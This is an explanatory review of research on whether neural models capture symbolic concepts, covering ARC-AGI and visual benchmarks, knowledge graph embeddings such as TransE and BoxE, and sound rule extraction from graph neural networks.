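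The ARC Prize Foundation believes the leading models were trained on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. One sign is that a Gemini 3 model used ARC's number-to-colour mapping even though the prompt had not mentioned it. High scores on those two tests are therefore weaker evidence of reasoning about new concepts. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its designers required each game to differ from existing games and from the others in the set.

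The winning models also write their own symbolic descriptions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. People can read these notes, but they may not contain everything the model relied on. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It rose to 99.9% in a set-up that also compressed long conversations and preserved the model's internal reasoning, which the testers couldn't see.

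ARC tests use clean grids meant to make perception easy, but matching a rule to a picture can still go wrong. *StemBind* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 multimodal models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 2,298 visual puzzles. Models had to identify what each picture contained, which rule governed it, and which option completed it. When a model got the first two right, it still chose the wrong option 51.2% of the time. Tests that gave models correct intermediate steps also pointed to applying the rule to the particular objects in the picture as the main source of failure. Some of the gap may come from the format, since a model can pick the right rule from a list even if it could not have found it alone. The study also predates the models that solved ARC-AGI-3.

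Newer models still make mistakes in perception. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and close variant of a question, the average was 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

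The difference is largest on natural scenes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents 522 questions about what photographs, paintings and video clips imply without showing directly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. One photograph shows horses pulling ploughs, and the question is whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, so the answer is yes, but Astra answered on all three attempts that they hung slack.

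## What do knowledge graph embeddings capture about entities and rules?

Knowledge graph embeddings capture broad classes of entities well and narrow ones poorly, and each model's scoring function limits which rules its vectors can represent. These models provide a cleaner test of the gap between embeddings and symbolic concepts than image models do, because the facts in a knowledge graph are already symbolic. Researchers can compare the vectors directly with the graph they were trained on, without having to account for errors in interpreting images.

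### Recovering an entity's class

Many people use knowledge graph embeddings to group entities or recommend similar items, assuming that similar entities have nearby vectors. Jain, Kalo and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?* by trying to recover each entity's class from its vector. They used six embedding methods, including TransE, RESCAL and DistMult, on two standard graphs. Yago3-10 has 123,181 entities but only 37 relation types, and FB15K-237 has 14,541 entities and 237 relation types.

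The tests had three levels. At the first, the classifiers had to distinguish people, organizations, bodies of water and products. At the second, they had to distinguish, for example, artists, politicians, scientists, officeholders and writers. At the third, they had to distinguish ten kinds of scientist, such as physicists, chemists and linguists. The classifiers trained on 80% of the entities and predicted the classes of the rest.

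The classifiers did very well on the four broad classes, but on the kinds of scientist in Yago3-10, their F1 score fell below 20 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall, the share of right labels that get assigned. Clustering, which groups nearby vectors without seeing any labels, did worse than classification. So the members of a class don't necessarily lie close together, even when a classifier can identify them.

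Jain and colleagues also ran SDType, a statistical method that uses no vectors. To score an entity for a class, SDType takes each relation the entity has, finds the share of entities with that relation that belong to the class, and averages those shares. If 90% of the entities with one relation are writers and 50% of the entities with another are, an entity with both scores 70% for "writer". SDType did about as well as the embeddings on the narrowest classes.

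They take this as strong evidence that the embeddings fail to represent narrow classes, but they also attribute much of the failure to the graph. Physicists and chemists both have birthplaces and citizenships, and the relations that would distinguish them are missing or rare. A vector can't preserve a distinction that isn't in the graph, and if SDType also does badly on scientists, there may have been little to preserve. Classes with a few distinctive relations, such as musical instruments in Freebase, do form clusters. A fairer test would compare the vectors with the similarities that are in the graph.

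### Neighbours in the graph and neighbours in the space

Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023), in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?*, ran such a test. They count two entities as similar if the graph contains similar statements about them, and measure this with the Jaccard coefficient,

J(A, B) = |S_A ∩ S_B| / |S_A ∪ S_B|,

which is the number of statements the two entities share divided by the number of different statements about either.

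In one example, Bob plays the guitar, lives in Mannheim and has a friend called Anna. Julie plays the guitar, lives in Karlsruhe and has a friend called Roger. Bob and Julie share one of five distinct statements, so their similarity is 0.2. This count does not reflect that Mannheim and Karlsruhe are in the same part of Germany.

Hubert and colleagues therefore also compare two-step paths, leaving out the entity in the middle. For example, Bob and Julie both live somewhere in Germany, both live somewhere in Baden-Württemberg, and both have a friend who works for Vodafone. They share three of six paths, so their similarity is 0.5. If the paths kept the middle entity, the first two would not match, because one person lives in Mannheim and the other in Karlsruhe. And if Bob and Julie both lived in Mannheim, every fact about Mannheim would count again as something they shared.

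For each entity they then made two lists of nearest neighbours, one from the graph and one from the vectors, and compared them by rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1/k) Σ |G_d ∩ V_d| / d.

G_d and V_d are the first d entries of the graph list and the vector list, and the sum runs over d from 1 to k. Matches near the top of the lists count more. Suppose the lists have three entries each and share only Julie, who is first in the graph list. If she is also first in the vector list, the overlap is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61. If she is third in the vector list, it is (0 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.11.

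They tested seven link-prediction models and RDF2Vec, which trains word2vec on random walks through the graph as if they were sentences. The six graphs had about 2,000 to 25,000 entities each. The table gives results for six of the models on YAGO4-19K, using the top ten neighbours. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures link prediction by averaging 1/rank of the correct answers, so a correct answer ranked first counts as 1 and one ranked second counts as 0.5.

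| Model | Link prediction (MRR) | Overlap, one step | Overlap, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 0.676 | 0.215 | 0.271 |
| TransE | 0.762 | 0.301 | 0.362 |
| DistMult | 0.809 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
| BoxE | 0.895 | 0.146 | 0.231 |
| TuckER | 0.897 | 0.461 | 0.362 |
| ConvE | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.313 |

Random lists drawn from the graph's 18,960 entities would overlap by about 0.0003, so all these models preserve some similarity, though none preserves most of it. BoxE and TuckER are almost equally good at link prediction, yet TuckER's one-step overlap is three times as high. Someone who chose a model for a recommender system by its link-prediction score could easily pick the wrong one.

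Hubert and colleagues also correlated the two kinds of score across the six graphs, separately for each model. They describe the correlation as generally moderate at best, but high in two cases they could not explain, the top ten neighbours at one step and the top hundred at two steps. The labels on their chart seem to be out of order. BoxE's scores in their results table give a correlation of only 0.19 for the top ten at one step, but at two steps they give 0.87 for the top three and 0.78 for the top ten. TransE's scores show the same mismatch. Link prediction scores therefore do correlate with one kind of similarity across graphs, perhaps because some graphs are easier for both tasks. This is little help in choosing between models on the same graph, where BoxE and TuckER can differ so much.

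The models also differ in which entities they place close together. On YAGO4-19K, TransE had an overlap of 0.636 for Spanish municipalities and 0.325 for music playlists, while TuckER had 0.551 and 0.627. To find out why, Hubert and colleagues counted which relations an entity shares with its nearest neighbours. For music groups, genre made up 90% of the shared statements with TuckER and founding location made up 8%, compared with 60% and 32% with RDF2Vec. Two bands close together in TuckER's space are therefore likely to play the same kind of music, and in RDF2Vec's space they may also come from the same place. Most models relied on the same relations but weighted them differently.

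The Jaccard coefficient weights every statement equally, so a model that gives more weight to genre than to awards might match people's idea of a similar band better and still score lower. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models differ than that one is more correct than another.

### Symmetric relations in TransE

Representing a rule in a vector space is more demanding than representing similarity, because the rule must also hold for entities that nobody has added yet. Some scoring functions cannot represent certain rules, whatever the training data. The best-known example is TransE, which cannot represent symmetric relations such as Xiong's example has_friend.

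If Anna is Ben's friend, Ben is Anna's. With h for Anna, t for Ben and r for the relation, perfect scores for both facts require

h + r = t and t + r = h.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r = 0 and h = t. Anna and Ben therefore have the same vector, and any statement about Anna gets the same score as the matching statement about Ben. For example, "Ben plays the guitar" scores the same as "Anna plays the guitar". Ben's other friends must also have this vector, and so must their friends.

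Training doesn't demand perfect scores, but the conflict remains. By the triangle inequality,

‖h + r − t‖ + ‖t + r − h‖ ≥ 2‖h − t‖.

So the average distance for the two facts can't be less than the distance between the two friends. If Anna and Ben are 0.8 apart, the two facts about their friendship have an average score of at least 0.8, where 0 is a perfect score, so TransE can keep them apart only by making their friendship less plausible.

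Transitive relations also force r to be zero. For example, if a is an ancestor of b and b of c, then a is an ancestor of c, so r must satisfy a + r = b, b + r = c and a + r = c. Alam, van Harmelen and Acosta list both kinds of relation among TransE's obvious limitations in *Towards Semantically Enriched Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*.

DistMult and RotatE have other limits. DistMult gives a triple the same score when its head and tail are swapped, so it models every relation as symmetric, and (France, capitalOf, Paris) always scores the same as (Paris, capitalOf, France). RotatE represents a relation as a rotation. If friendship is a half-turn, applying it twice leads back to the start, so Anna at 30 degrees and Ben at 210 degrees can be friends in both directions while keeping different positions. But if Anna has a second friend, that friend must also be at 210 degrees, the same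 position as Ben.

A model is fully expressive if, for any set of facts, some choice of its vectors scores all those facts above a threshold and all other triples below it. Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto report in *Modelling Symbolic Knowledge using Neural Representations* that TransE is not fully expressive, while many other models are if their vectors have enough dimensions. Full expressivity only guarantees that a model can store facts, which is weaker than capturing a rule. For example, a fully expressive model can store every capital and its location, yet still give a low score to the location of a newly added capital.

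Plain vectors can encode a few rules. In an example from Bouraoui, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2022), *Integrating Ontologies and Vector Space Embeddings using Conceptual Spaces*, the dot product of a paper's vector and a subject's vector measures how relevant the subject is to the paper. If machine learning is at (1, 2) and artificial intelligence at (2, 3), a paper at (0.5, 1) scores 2.5 for the first and 4 for the second. If no paper's vector contains a negative number, any paper that passes a threshold for machine learning also passes it for artificial intelligence. Bouraoui and colleagues don't see how to encode more complex rules this way. Schockaert (2021), in *Modelling Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Attribute Dependencies with Embeddings*, studied models that build an entity's vector by pooling the vectors of its known attributes, and proved that some of the most popular kinds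 can't capture even basic if-then rules.

### Rules as containment

Regions can represent more rules than points can, because one region can lie inside another, as "sparrow" lies inside "bird" in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. In 2018 Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert extended this idea from properties to relations. They concatenated the vectors of two entities to represent each pair as a point in a larger space, and represented each relation as a region of that space.

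If each entity is a single number, a pair of entities, a head and a tail, is a point in a plane. Suppose mother_of covers the rectangle with heads from 0 to 1 and tails from 0 to 3, and parent_of covers heads from 0 to 2 with the same tails. The first rectangle lies inside the second, so every mother is a parent, including mothers added later. The reverse fails, since a head at 1.5 can be a parent but not a mother. Regions like these also make rules easier to read from the embedding, because we can check this rule by comparing the edges of the two rectangles.

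Longer rules use intersections and projections. Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto illustrate this with a region for "eats". To test the rule that carnivores eat only animals, one takes the part of this region where the eater is a carnivore and checks whether everything eaten there falls inside the region for "animal".

BoxE (2020) applies this idea with boxes, which are rectangles in any number of dimensions. Each relation has one box for heads and one for tails. Each entity has a position and a "bump", a vector that shifts the entity it is paired with. A triple counts as true if the head's position plus the tail's bump lies in the head box, and the tail's position plus the head's bump lies in the tail box.

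This solves the problem of symmetry. In one dimension, suppose both boxes for has_friend run from 0 to 1. Anna is at 2 with a bump of −3.5, and Ben is at 4 with a bump of −1.5. Each one's bump moves the other to 0.5, which is inside both boxes, so has_friend holds in both directions even though Anna and Ben are still two units apart. Any relation with identical head and tail boxes is symmetric.

But BoxE can't guarantee a rule that chains two facts together. Take the rule that if a person x comes from a city y, and y lies in a country z, then x comes from z. The two conditions involve four sums: x with y's bump, y with x's bump, y with z's bump, and z with y's bump. Now raise the positions of x and z by 100 and lower y's bump by 100. All four sums stay the same, so both conditions still hold. The conclusion, however, depends on x plus z's bump, which has gone up by 100 and left any box of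 ordinary size. TransE, for all its trouble with friendship, holds this kind of rule easily when the relations are different. If h + r = m and m + s = t, then h + (r + s) = t, so the relation in the conclusion only needs the vector r + s. (If the facts fit only approximately, their errors can add up.)

"Or" and "not" are difficult for boxes as well. Alam and colleagues explain that boxes replaced balls in models of this kind because the overlap of two boxes is always a box, while the overlap of two balls is not a ball. But "or" is difficult because the smallest box that contains two separate boxes also contains the space between them, so a box for "cats or cars" would include things that are neither. "Not" is difficult because the region outside a box isn't a box. None of the three box methods that Alam and colleagues compare supports "or" or "not".

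Less regular regions could express more, but they are hard to learn. Bouraoui and colleagues point out that there are often fewer known examples of a concept than dimensions in the space, and usually no counterexamples. Researchers therefore have to assume a simple shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid. Another option is to divide the space between competing concepts. A songbook unlike any in the training data may still get the right label because it is closer to other songbooks than to brochures or guidebooks. This requires knowing which concepts compete, which existing ontologies seldom specify.

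### Do facts without a schema have any semantics?

Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and his coauthors Alam and Acosta raise a more basic objection in the same survey. Most embedding methods train only on a graph's facts and ignore its schema, which defines the classes and how they and the relations depend on each other. Alam and colleagues argue that this reduces a knowledge graph to a "data graph" of relations, "none of which carries any computer-interpretable semantics".

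The paper uses "semantics" in the formal sense. If a schema contains the rule that isCapitalOf implies isLocatedIn, and the graph states that Paris is the capital of France, a program can conclude with certainty that Paris is located in France. A model trained on triples gives that fact a score, which may be high or low. The paper adds that even models that use class hierarchies are unsuitable for deduction because they can express too little.

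On the distributional view of meaning, words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. Hubert and colleagues apply the same principle to entities when they compare the statements about Bob and Julie. On this view, an embedding can capture meaning without supporting any proof. Bouraoui and colleagues add that vectors support a kind of inference that rules don't. In their example, an ontology lists several fields of artificial intelligence but omits planning, so no rule can establish that a paper on planning is about artificial intelligence. But if the vector for planning is very close to the vector for knowledge representation, which is listed, a program can plausibly infer that the paper is about artificial intelligence.

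One can partly test the dispute by checking whether models learn the schema's restrictions from facts alone, such as that wasBornIn should connect a person to a place. Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023), in *Schema First! Learn Versatile Knowledge Graph Embeddings by Capturing Semantics with MASCHInE*, measured the share of each model's top ten answers that had a permitted class. On a Freebase graph, all five models they trained without the schema scored above 92%. On YAGO14k, TransE scored 97.1% and DistMult only 49.0%, although DistMult was much better at ranking the right answer highly (an MRR of 0.899 against 0.766).

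These models absorb some of the schema, so "no semantics" is too strong if it means that the vectors reflect nothing of what the relations mean. Van Harmelen's narrower point about inference is still right, because a program that applied the schema would never put a person in the answer to "where was she born?". Hubert and colleagues also trained the models on a small graph made from the schema before training them on the facts. On YAGO14k, this raised TuckER's share of permitted answers from 82.1% to 93.9% and barely changed its MRR. It raised DistMult's share to 99.9% but cut its MRR to 0.289. The schema evidently contained information that the models had not learned from the facts, and some models could use it with little change in MRR.

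Training on facts alone can also penalize true facts that are missing from the graph. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, but Sousa and Paulheim (2025) note in *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* that most methods treat missing triples as false. This does little harm for hasCapital, since a country usually has one capital. But a person can have several employers, so training may lower the score of a true worksAt fact because nobody has recorded it.

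Since 2022 or so, more researchers have tried to embed the schema along with the facts. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) examines what the geometry of these embeddings means in logical terms. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) contrasts embeddings with systems that don't use vectors, such as AnyBURL, which learns explicit rules from a graph and applies them to predict new facts. In these systems, the graph, the rules and the predictions are all in symbols that people can be expected to read.

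### New axes with chosen names

With a trained embedding, a third option is to look for named directions in it. Bouraoui and colleagues describe a method that does this for films. For each word in the films' descriptions, the method trains a linear classifier to separate the films whose descriptions use the word from the rest. If the classifier succeeds, the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes a candidate axis. The method then groups similar candidates. One group contains "scary", "shivers" and "creeps", and another contains "romantic", "lovers" and "kisses". Others are more like themes than scales, such as one about zombies and vampires.

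InterpretE, from a later paper by Jain and colleagues, brings the technique to knowledge graphs, but a person chooses the properties. It works in three steps:

1. Pick a class, such as "person", and turn its most common relations and values into yes-or-no features, such as "born in Europe".
2. For each feature, train a support vector machine on the original vectors. This is a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between entities with the feature and those without it.
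3. Use each entity's signed distance from that boundary as its new coordinate.

The new coordinate of an entity with vector u is w·u + b, where w is a boundary direction of length one and b is an offset. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.5, an entity at (1, 0.5) gets 0.5 and counts as born in Europe because the value is positive, while an entity at (0, 0.25) gets −0.3 and doesn't. Four features give each entity a vector of four named coordinates.

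Jain and colleagues tested InterpretE with five embedding models. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, to measure how well the classifiers did on unseen entities. On Yago3-10, kappa was at least 0.99 for gender and between 0.84 and 0.94 for being born in Europe, Asia or North America. It was lower for film genres in FB15K-237, between 0.65 and 0.72. The new spaces also scored higher on simtop10, a measure of semantic similarity, which rose from about 0.21 to between 0.72 and 0.81 for film genres. That improvement is unsurprising because the axes were built from the genres. The kappa scores are more informative because they show that the original vectors contain enough information to predict these properties for unseen entities.

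A classifier may be able to read a property from an embedding even if the original model doesn't use that property. Suppose a DistMult model has two numbers per entity, and the second is 1 for people born in Europe and −1 for everyone else. A classifier can read from the second number whether someone was born in Europe. But if a relation has the weights (1, 0), its score is h₁t₁, so changing the second number has no effect on it. The vector therefore encodes whether someone was born in Europe, but this doesn't explain that relation's predictions. Testing whether a direction matters requires moving entities along it and checking whether the predictions change.

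The name of an axis may also be wrong. If the vectors mainly reflect which club a footballer plays for, and most players at European clubs were born in Europe, a classifier trained on birthplaces could do well by detecting clubs. It would misclassify a Brazilian who plays in Madrid, but a few such errors would hardly lower its kappa.

The derived spaces also leave out differences between models. For cities labelled by continent, all five models scored between 0.989 and 0.996 on simtop10 after InterpretE, although Hubert and colleagues found that such models differ considerably in which entities they represent as similar. An explanation specific to TransE would have to preserve whatever distinguishes it from DistMult.

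Jain and colleagues present InterpretE's output as alternative vectors for tasks such as finding similar entities, not as an explanation of the original model, and they do not expect these vectors to compete at link prediction. If a recommender system used them, we could truthfully say that it suggested a film because of the film's genre. It would be harder to explain why one film scores 0.7 for comedy and another 0.2, because each score is still a weighted sum of a hundred or more unnamed numbers.

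## Can the behaviour of a graph neural network be written down as rules?

Rules can describe some graph neural networks (GNNs) exactly. But in the main study of R-GCN, a popular GNN for knowledge graphs, no rule always held for networks trained in the usual way, even when their accuracy was above 99%. It is natural to look for rules in GNNs because, like rules with variables, they also work for entities added after training.

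### What GNNs can express in principle

First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) studied yes-or-no questions about a node written in this logic. They proved that a GNN can answer such a question correctly on every graph exactly when the question can also be written in graded modal logic, which can refer to a node's own label but to other nodes only by counting neighbours. For example, a GNN can answer "Is this node red, with at least two blue neighbours?" but not "Is this node red, and does some node not connected to it have two blue neighbours?", because the other node could be anywhere in the graph and a GNN with L layers gets no information from nodes more than L steps away.

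To show that GNNs can answer the permitted questions, Barceló and colleagues build a network with one number in each vector for each part of the question. Let σ(z) = min(max(0, z), 1), which cuts off values below 0 and above 1. For the question about red and blue, one layer computes

b = σ(number of blue neighbours − 1),

which is 1 if there are at least two blue neighbours and 0 otherwise. The next layer computes σ(red + b − 1), which is 1 only if the node is red and b is 1. Every number in this network has a readable meaning because a person chose the weights.

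GNNs can also answer questions that first-order logic can't express. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives the example "there are more p-neighbours than q-neighbours", which a network can check by subtracting one count from the other. Other designs remove the limit on distance by giving every layer a summary of the whole graph. Barceló and colleagues proved that such networks can answer every question in C2, a logic that uses only two variables but can count. They left open whether the networks could answer any other first-order questions. Hauke and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2* that they can, for example whether the arrows in a graph put all its nodes in a single order.

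These results concern networks that someone could build. Training may produce something quite different.

### Sound and complete rules

Most of the work on trained GNNs uses Datalog, a standard language for rules of the form "body implies head". A rule is sound for a network if the network also predicts everything the rule derives, whatever the dataset. A set of rules is complete if it derives everything the network predicts. If r(D) is the set of facts that the rules derive from a dataset D, and N(D) is the set that the network predicts,

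sound: r(D) ⊆ N(D) for every D,
complete: N(D) ⊆ r(D) for every D.

Rules that are both sound and complete are an exact translation of the network. A sound rule on its own is still useful because it correctly explains some of the predictions.

Datalog rules without "not" are monotonic, which means that adding facts never cancels a conclusion. A dataset that satisfies the body of a rule still satisfies it when it gains more facts. Networks need not be monotonic. Suppose a network labels a node U if its score is at least 1. Having an R-neighbour adds 2 to the score, and each Q-neighbour subtracts 0.5. A node with one R-neighbour and no Q-neighbours scores 2 and gets the label. Two Q-neighbours lower the score to 1, which is still enough, but a third lowers it to 0.5 and the node loses the label. The rule "if x has an R-neighbour, then x is U" is therefore not sound for this network.

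Adding conditions to the rule's body doesn't make the rule sound. Even if a second R-neighbour added another 2 to the score, seven Q-facts would lower it from 4 to 0.5. Enough Q-facts can cancel the prediction whatever a rule requires, so this network has no sound rule for U.

### Testing a trained network

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* turns this argument into tests that a program can run on a network's weights. Matthew Morris and three coauthors studied a version of R-GCN that adds up the neighbours' vectors. They call each position in a layer's vectors a channel, and each output channel stands for one kind of prediction, such as the label U. What matters is how a channel's value can change when someone adds facts:

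- A safe channel depends only on non-negative weights, all the way back to the input, so its value can't fall.
- A stable channel's value never changes.
- An increasing channel's value can't fall, although negative weights may be involved. If a value can only drop, say from 3 to 1, then multiplying it by −2 gives a value that rises, from −6 to −2.
- An unbounded channel's value can go as low as one likes if someone adds the right facts.

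Every safe channel is also increasing or stable. For all these channels, a method from *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) can check a rule with only a few runs of the network. It builds the smallest datasets that satisfy the rule's body and checks whether the network predicts the head for each one. For "R(x, y) implies U(x)", one dataset contains only R(a, b), and another contains only R(a, a), since x and y may be the same entity. If the network predicts U(a) in both cases, the rule is sound. Any other dataset that satisfies the body contains a copy of one of these two, and its extra facts can't lower the score.

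No rule for an unbounded channel is sound. Suppose a two-layer network has such a channel, and a rule for it derives its head for a node a in some dataset. We can connect a new node b to a, and d more new nodes to b. If the new nodes have suitable labels and relations, b's value in the first layer eventually grows in proportion to d, and the second layer subtracts a multiple of it from a's score. Nothing else in a's score depends on d. If the score would otherwise be 5, the threshold is 1, and each of the d nodes subtracts 0.1, then 41 of them bring the score down to 0.9. The network no longer predicts the head, but the rule still derives it. The argument works whatever the rule's body is.

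### Accuracy and extractable rules

The study then used standard knowledge graphs with planted rules, whose consequences were added as facts. One dataset, based on WordNet, contains many consequences of rules such as "R(x, y) implies S(x, y)", which should make these rules as easy as possible to learn. A standard R-GCN reached 99.66% accuracy on it, yet every output channel was unbounded, so the network had no sound rules. The standard R-GCNs trained on the study's other datasets also had only unbounded output channels and no sound rules.

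They also trained a version in which they set every negative weight to zero after each training step, which makes every channel safe. The table compares the two versions on four of the datasets. The last column counts only planted rules without "not".

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard R-GCN | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Planted rules that were sound with non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
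| WordNet with simple planted rules | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Freebase with simple planted rules | 98.87% | 99.67% | 51.9% |
| WordNet with planted rules, some containing "not" | 89.0% | 66.87% | 52% |
| NELLv1, a standard benchmark with no planted rules | 60.4% | 91.94% | – |

On the first dataset, non-negative weights made nearly all the planted rules sound without reducing accuracy. The mixed dataset was much harder for this version because some of its planted rules have the form "R(x, y) and no S(y, z) implies T(x, y)". To follow such a rule, a network has to let an S-fact cancel a prediction, which non-negative weights prevent. The false examples for these rules contained both the R-fact and the S-fact, so the test penalised networks that ignored the exception.

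A compromise between the two versions did little better on the mixed data. After each pass through the training data, the researchers set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels were stable or increasing. When they required at least one such channel, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 79.48%, and none of the planted rules became sound. When they required more than half of the channels to be stable or increasing, accuracy was 69.59%, and 30% of the planted rules without "not" were sound.

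Part of the large gain on NELLv1 may come from a poorly chosen threshold for how high a score must be to count as "yes". The set-up can predict a fact about two entities only if they already appear together in some input fact. Few pairs in the validation data did, which left little evidence for choosing the threshold. The area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was slightly higher for the standard network on the validation data (0.080 against 0.074).

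Setting negative weights to zero is one way to make a network monotonic, meaning that its "yes" answers stay "yes" whenever nodes, links or labels are added. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) proves that every monotonic network has an equivalent one with non-negative weights, so restricting the weights doesn't reduce what monotonic networks can express. Monotonicity itself does limit them. They can determine whether a node has at least two blue neighbours, but not whether it has exactly two or an even number. The theorem covers graphs with a single kind of link, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the equivalent network.

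Wałęga and Cuenca Grau also explain why such a network always has a finite description. A monotonic network outputs "yes" for a node whenever the node's surroundings contain one of certain minimal patterns, such as a node with two blue neighbours. They prove that the list of patterns is finite for a network with a fixed number of layers, though it can still be far too long to read. Joining the patterns with "or" gives a formula that matches the network exactly. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) likewise derives a logical characterisation of monotonic GNNs.

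### Does a rule have to hold on every dataset?

The definition of soundness is strict because it covers every possible dataset, including those that contradict basic facts about the world. Suppose that Q in the earlier example stands for hasBiologicalParent. Nobody has more than two biological parents, so on any correct dataset a person with an R-neighbour scores at least 1 and gets the label. The rule agrees with the network about every real person, but it is still unsound because a dataset could list three biological parents for someone.

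A network with 99.66% accuracy on data built largely from the planted rules must agree with those rules in nearly all the test cases, so the result for R-GCN doesn't show that the standard networks failed to learn them. The proof shows that this agreement depends on the rest of the graph. The experiments count sound rules, so they can't distinguish a rule that fails after one ordinary fact is added from a rule that fails only after a million strange ones are. It would help to know how many realistic facts it takes to make the network stop following each planted rule. The paper names relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

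The strict definition is still useful when the graph will change. Suppose a network flags suspicious accounts and lowers an account's score slightly for each follower. A rule that matched the network on all past accounts could fail once someone bought a thousand followers. Soundness guarantees that this won't happen.

Other researchers aim only for high fidelity, meaning that the rules often agree with the model on the data at hand. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) work with a simplified type of GNN. For each node, they find a minimal set of features, belonging to that node or to others, that is enough to fix the predicted class. They then train decision trees on these sets and turn the trees into rules. The rules are compact and have high fidelity on benchmark datasets. This is good evidence that they will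 agree with the model on similar data, but it doesn't guarantee that they will on a graph with a different structure.

### Rules with "not"

Another response is to allow rules with exceptions. *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) studies GNNs that take the largest value among a node's neighbours instead of the sum. In the example with R and Q, three Q-neighbours would count the same as one. A node with an R-neighbour would score at least 1.5, so "if x has an R-neighbour, then x is U" would be sound despite the negative weight. If the weight for Q were −1.5, any Q-neighbour would lower that node's score to 0.5, and the exact rule would be "if x has an R-neighbour and no Q-neighbour, then x is U".

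Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau prove that every network of this kind, with weights of either sign, is equivalent to a set of Datalog rules with "not". Taking the largest value, unlike adding, allows only finitely many different numbers to appear in the vectors, so the rules can list what the network does with each combination of those numbers.

The list of rules is usually far too long to be an explanation. With ten possible labels and five relations, the first layer has 2¹⁰ possibilities for the node itself and 2¹⁰ for its neighbours under each relation, which multiply to 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, rules for every number the layer computes. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau therefore also give a practical method for explaining one prediction at a time.

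### Networks that average

Many GNNs average the vectors of a node's neighbours, so adding neighbours can remove a prediction even if no weight is negative. If a node's only neighbour has a certain label, the average for that label is 1. Adding nine neighbours without the label lowers the average to 0.1.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied a broad class of monotonic rules for mean-aggregation networks with non-negative weights. They showed that any sound rule in the class follows from simpler sound rules that mention only the node's own labels and whether it has any neighbour under a given relation. These simpler rules don't mention the neighbours' labels, because enough unlabelled neighbours would dilute them to almost nothing in the average. Some of these networks have no exact translation into first-order logic,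 such as one that picks out exactly the nodes for which at least half the neighbours have a label.

On a dataset with planted symmetric rules of the form "R(x, y) implies R(y, x)", an averaging network with non-negative weights reached 100% accuracy but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules per training run. In the 2024 study, a network that added up its neighbours also reached 100%, and all the planted rules were sound for it. To predict facts about pairs of entities, both set-ups represent each pair as a node, so (x, y) and (y, x) are neighbours. Applying a symmetric rule therefore means using a neighbour's label, which averaging makes unreliable.

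Morris and Horrocks can still give a sound rule for any single prediction by fully describing the node's surroundings, including the exact number of neighbours. On a dataset about universities, these rules averaged 25 parts. Using a simpler sound rule whenever one was available reduced the average to 11, which is still a lot to read.

Some of the short rules exposed mistakes in the networks. One sound rule had no conditions and concluded that everything is a publication, a mistake that isn't apparent from the network's accuracy of about 91.5%. Publications have no incoming links in this dataset, so the network receives no information from neighbours that would help it recognise them.

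### GNNs with scoring functions

Many systems for predicting missing facts use a GNN to compute the entities' vectors and then a scoring function, such as DistMult, to rate each triple. Unlike the set-up in the R-GCN study, these systems can predict links between entities that don't yet appear together in any fact. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extended the search for sound rules to them. The scoring function has to be monotonic too, which means a triple's score must not fall when the numbers in the entities' vectors rise.

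TransE can't be made monotonic. In one dimension, a head at 1, a relation of 1 and a tail at 2 give a distance of zero, which is the best possible score. If new facts raise the head to 3, the distance becomes 2 and the triple looks less plausible. The head and tail have opposite signs in h + r − t, so no choice of r avoids the problem. RESCAL and DistMult only multiply and add, so non-negative weights are enough to make them monotonic.

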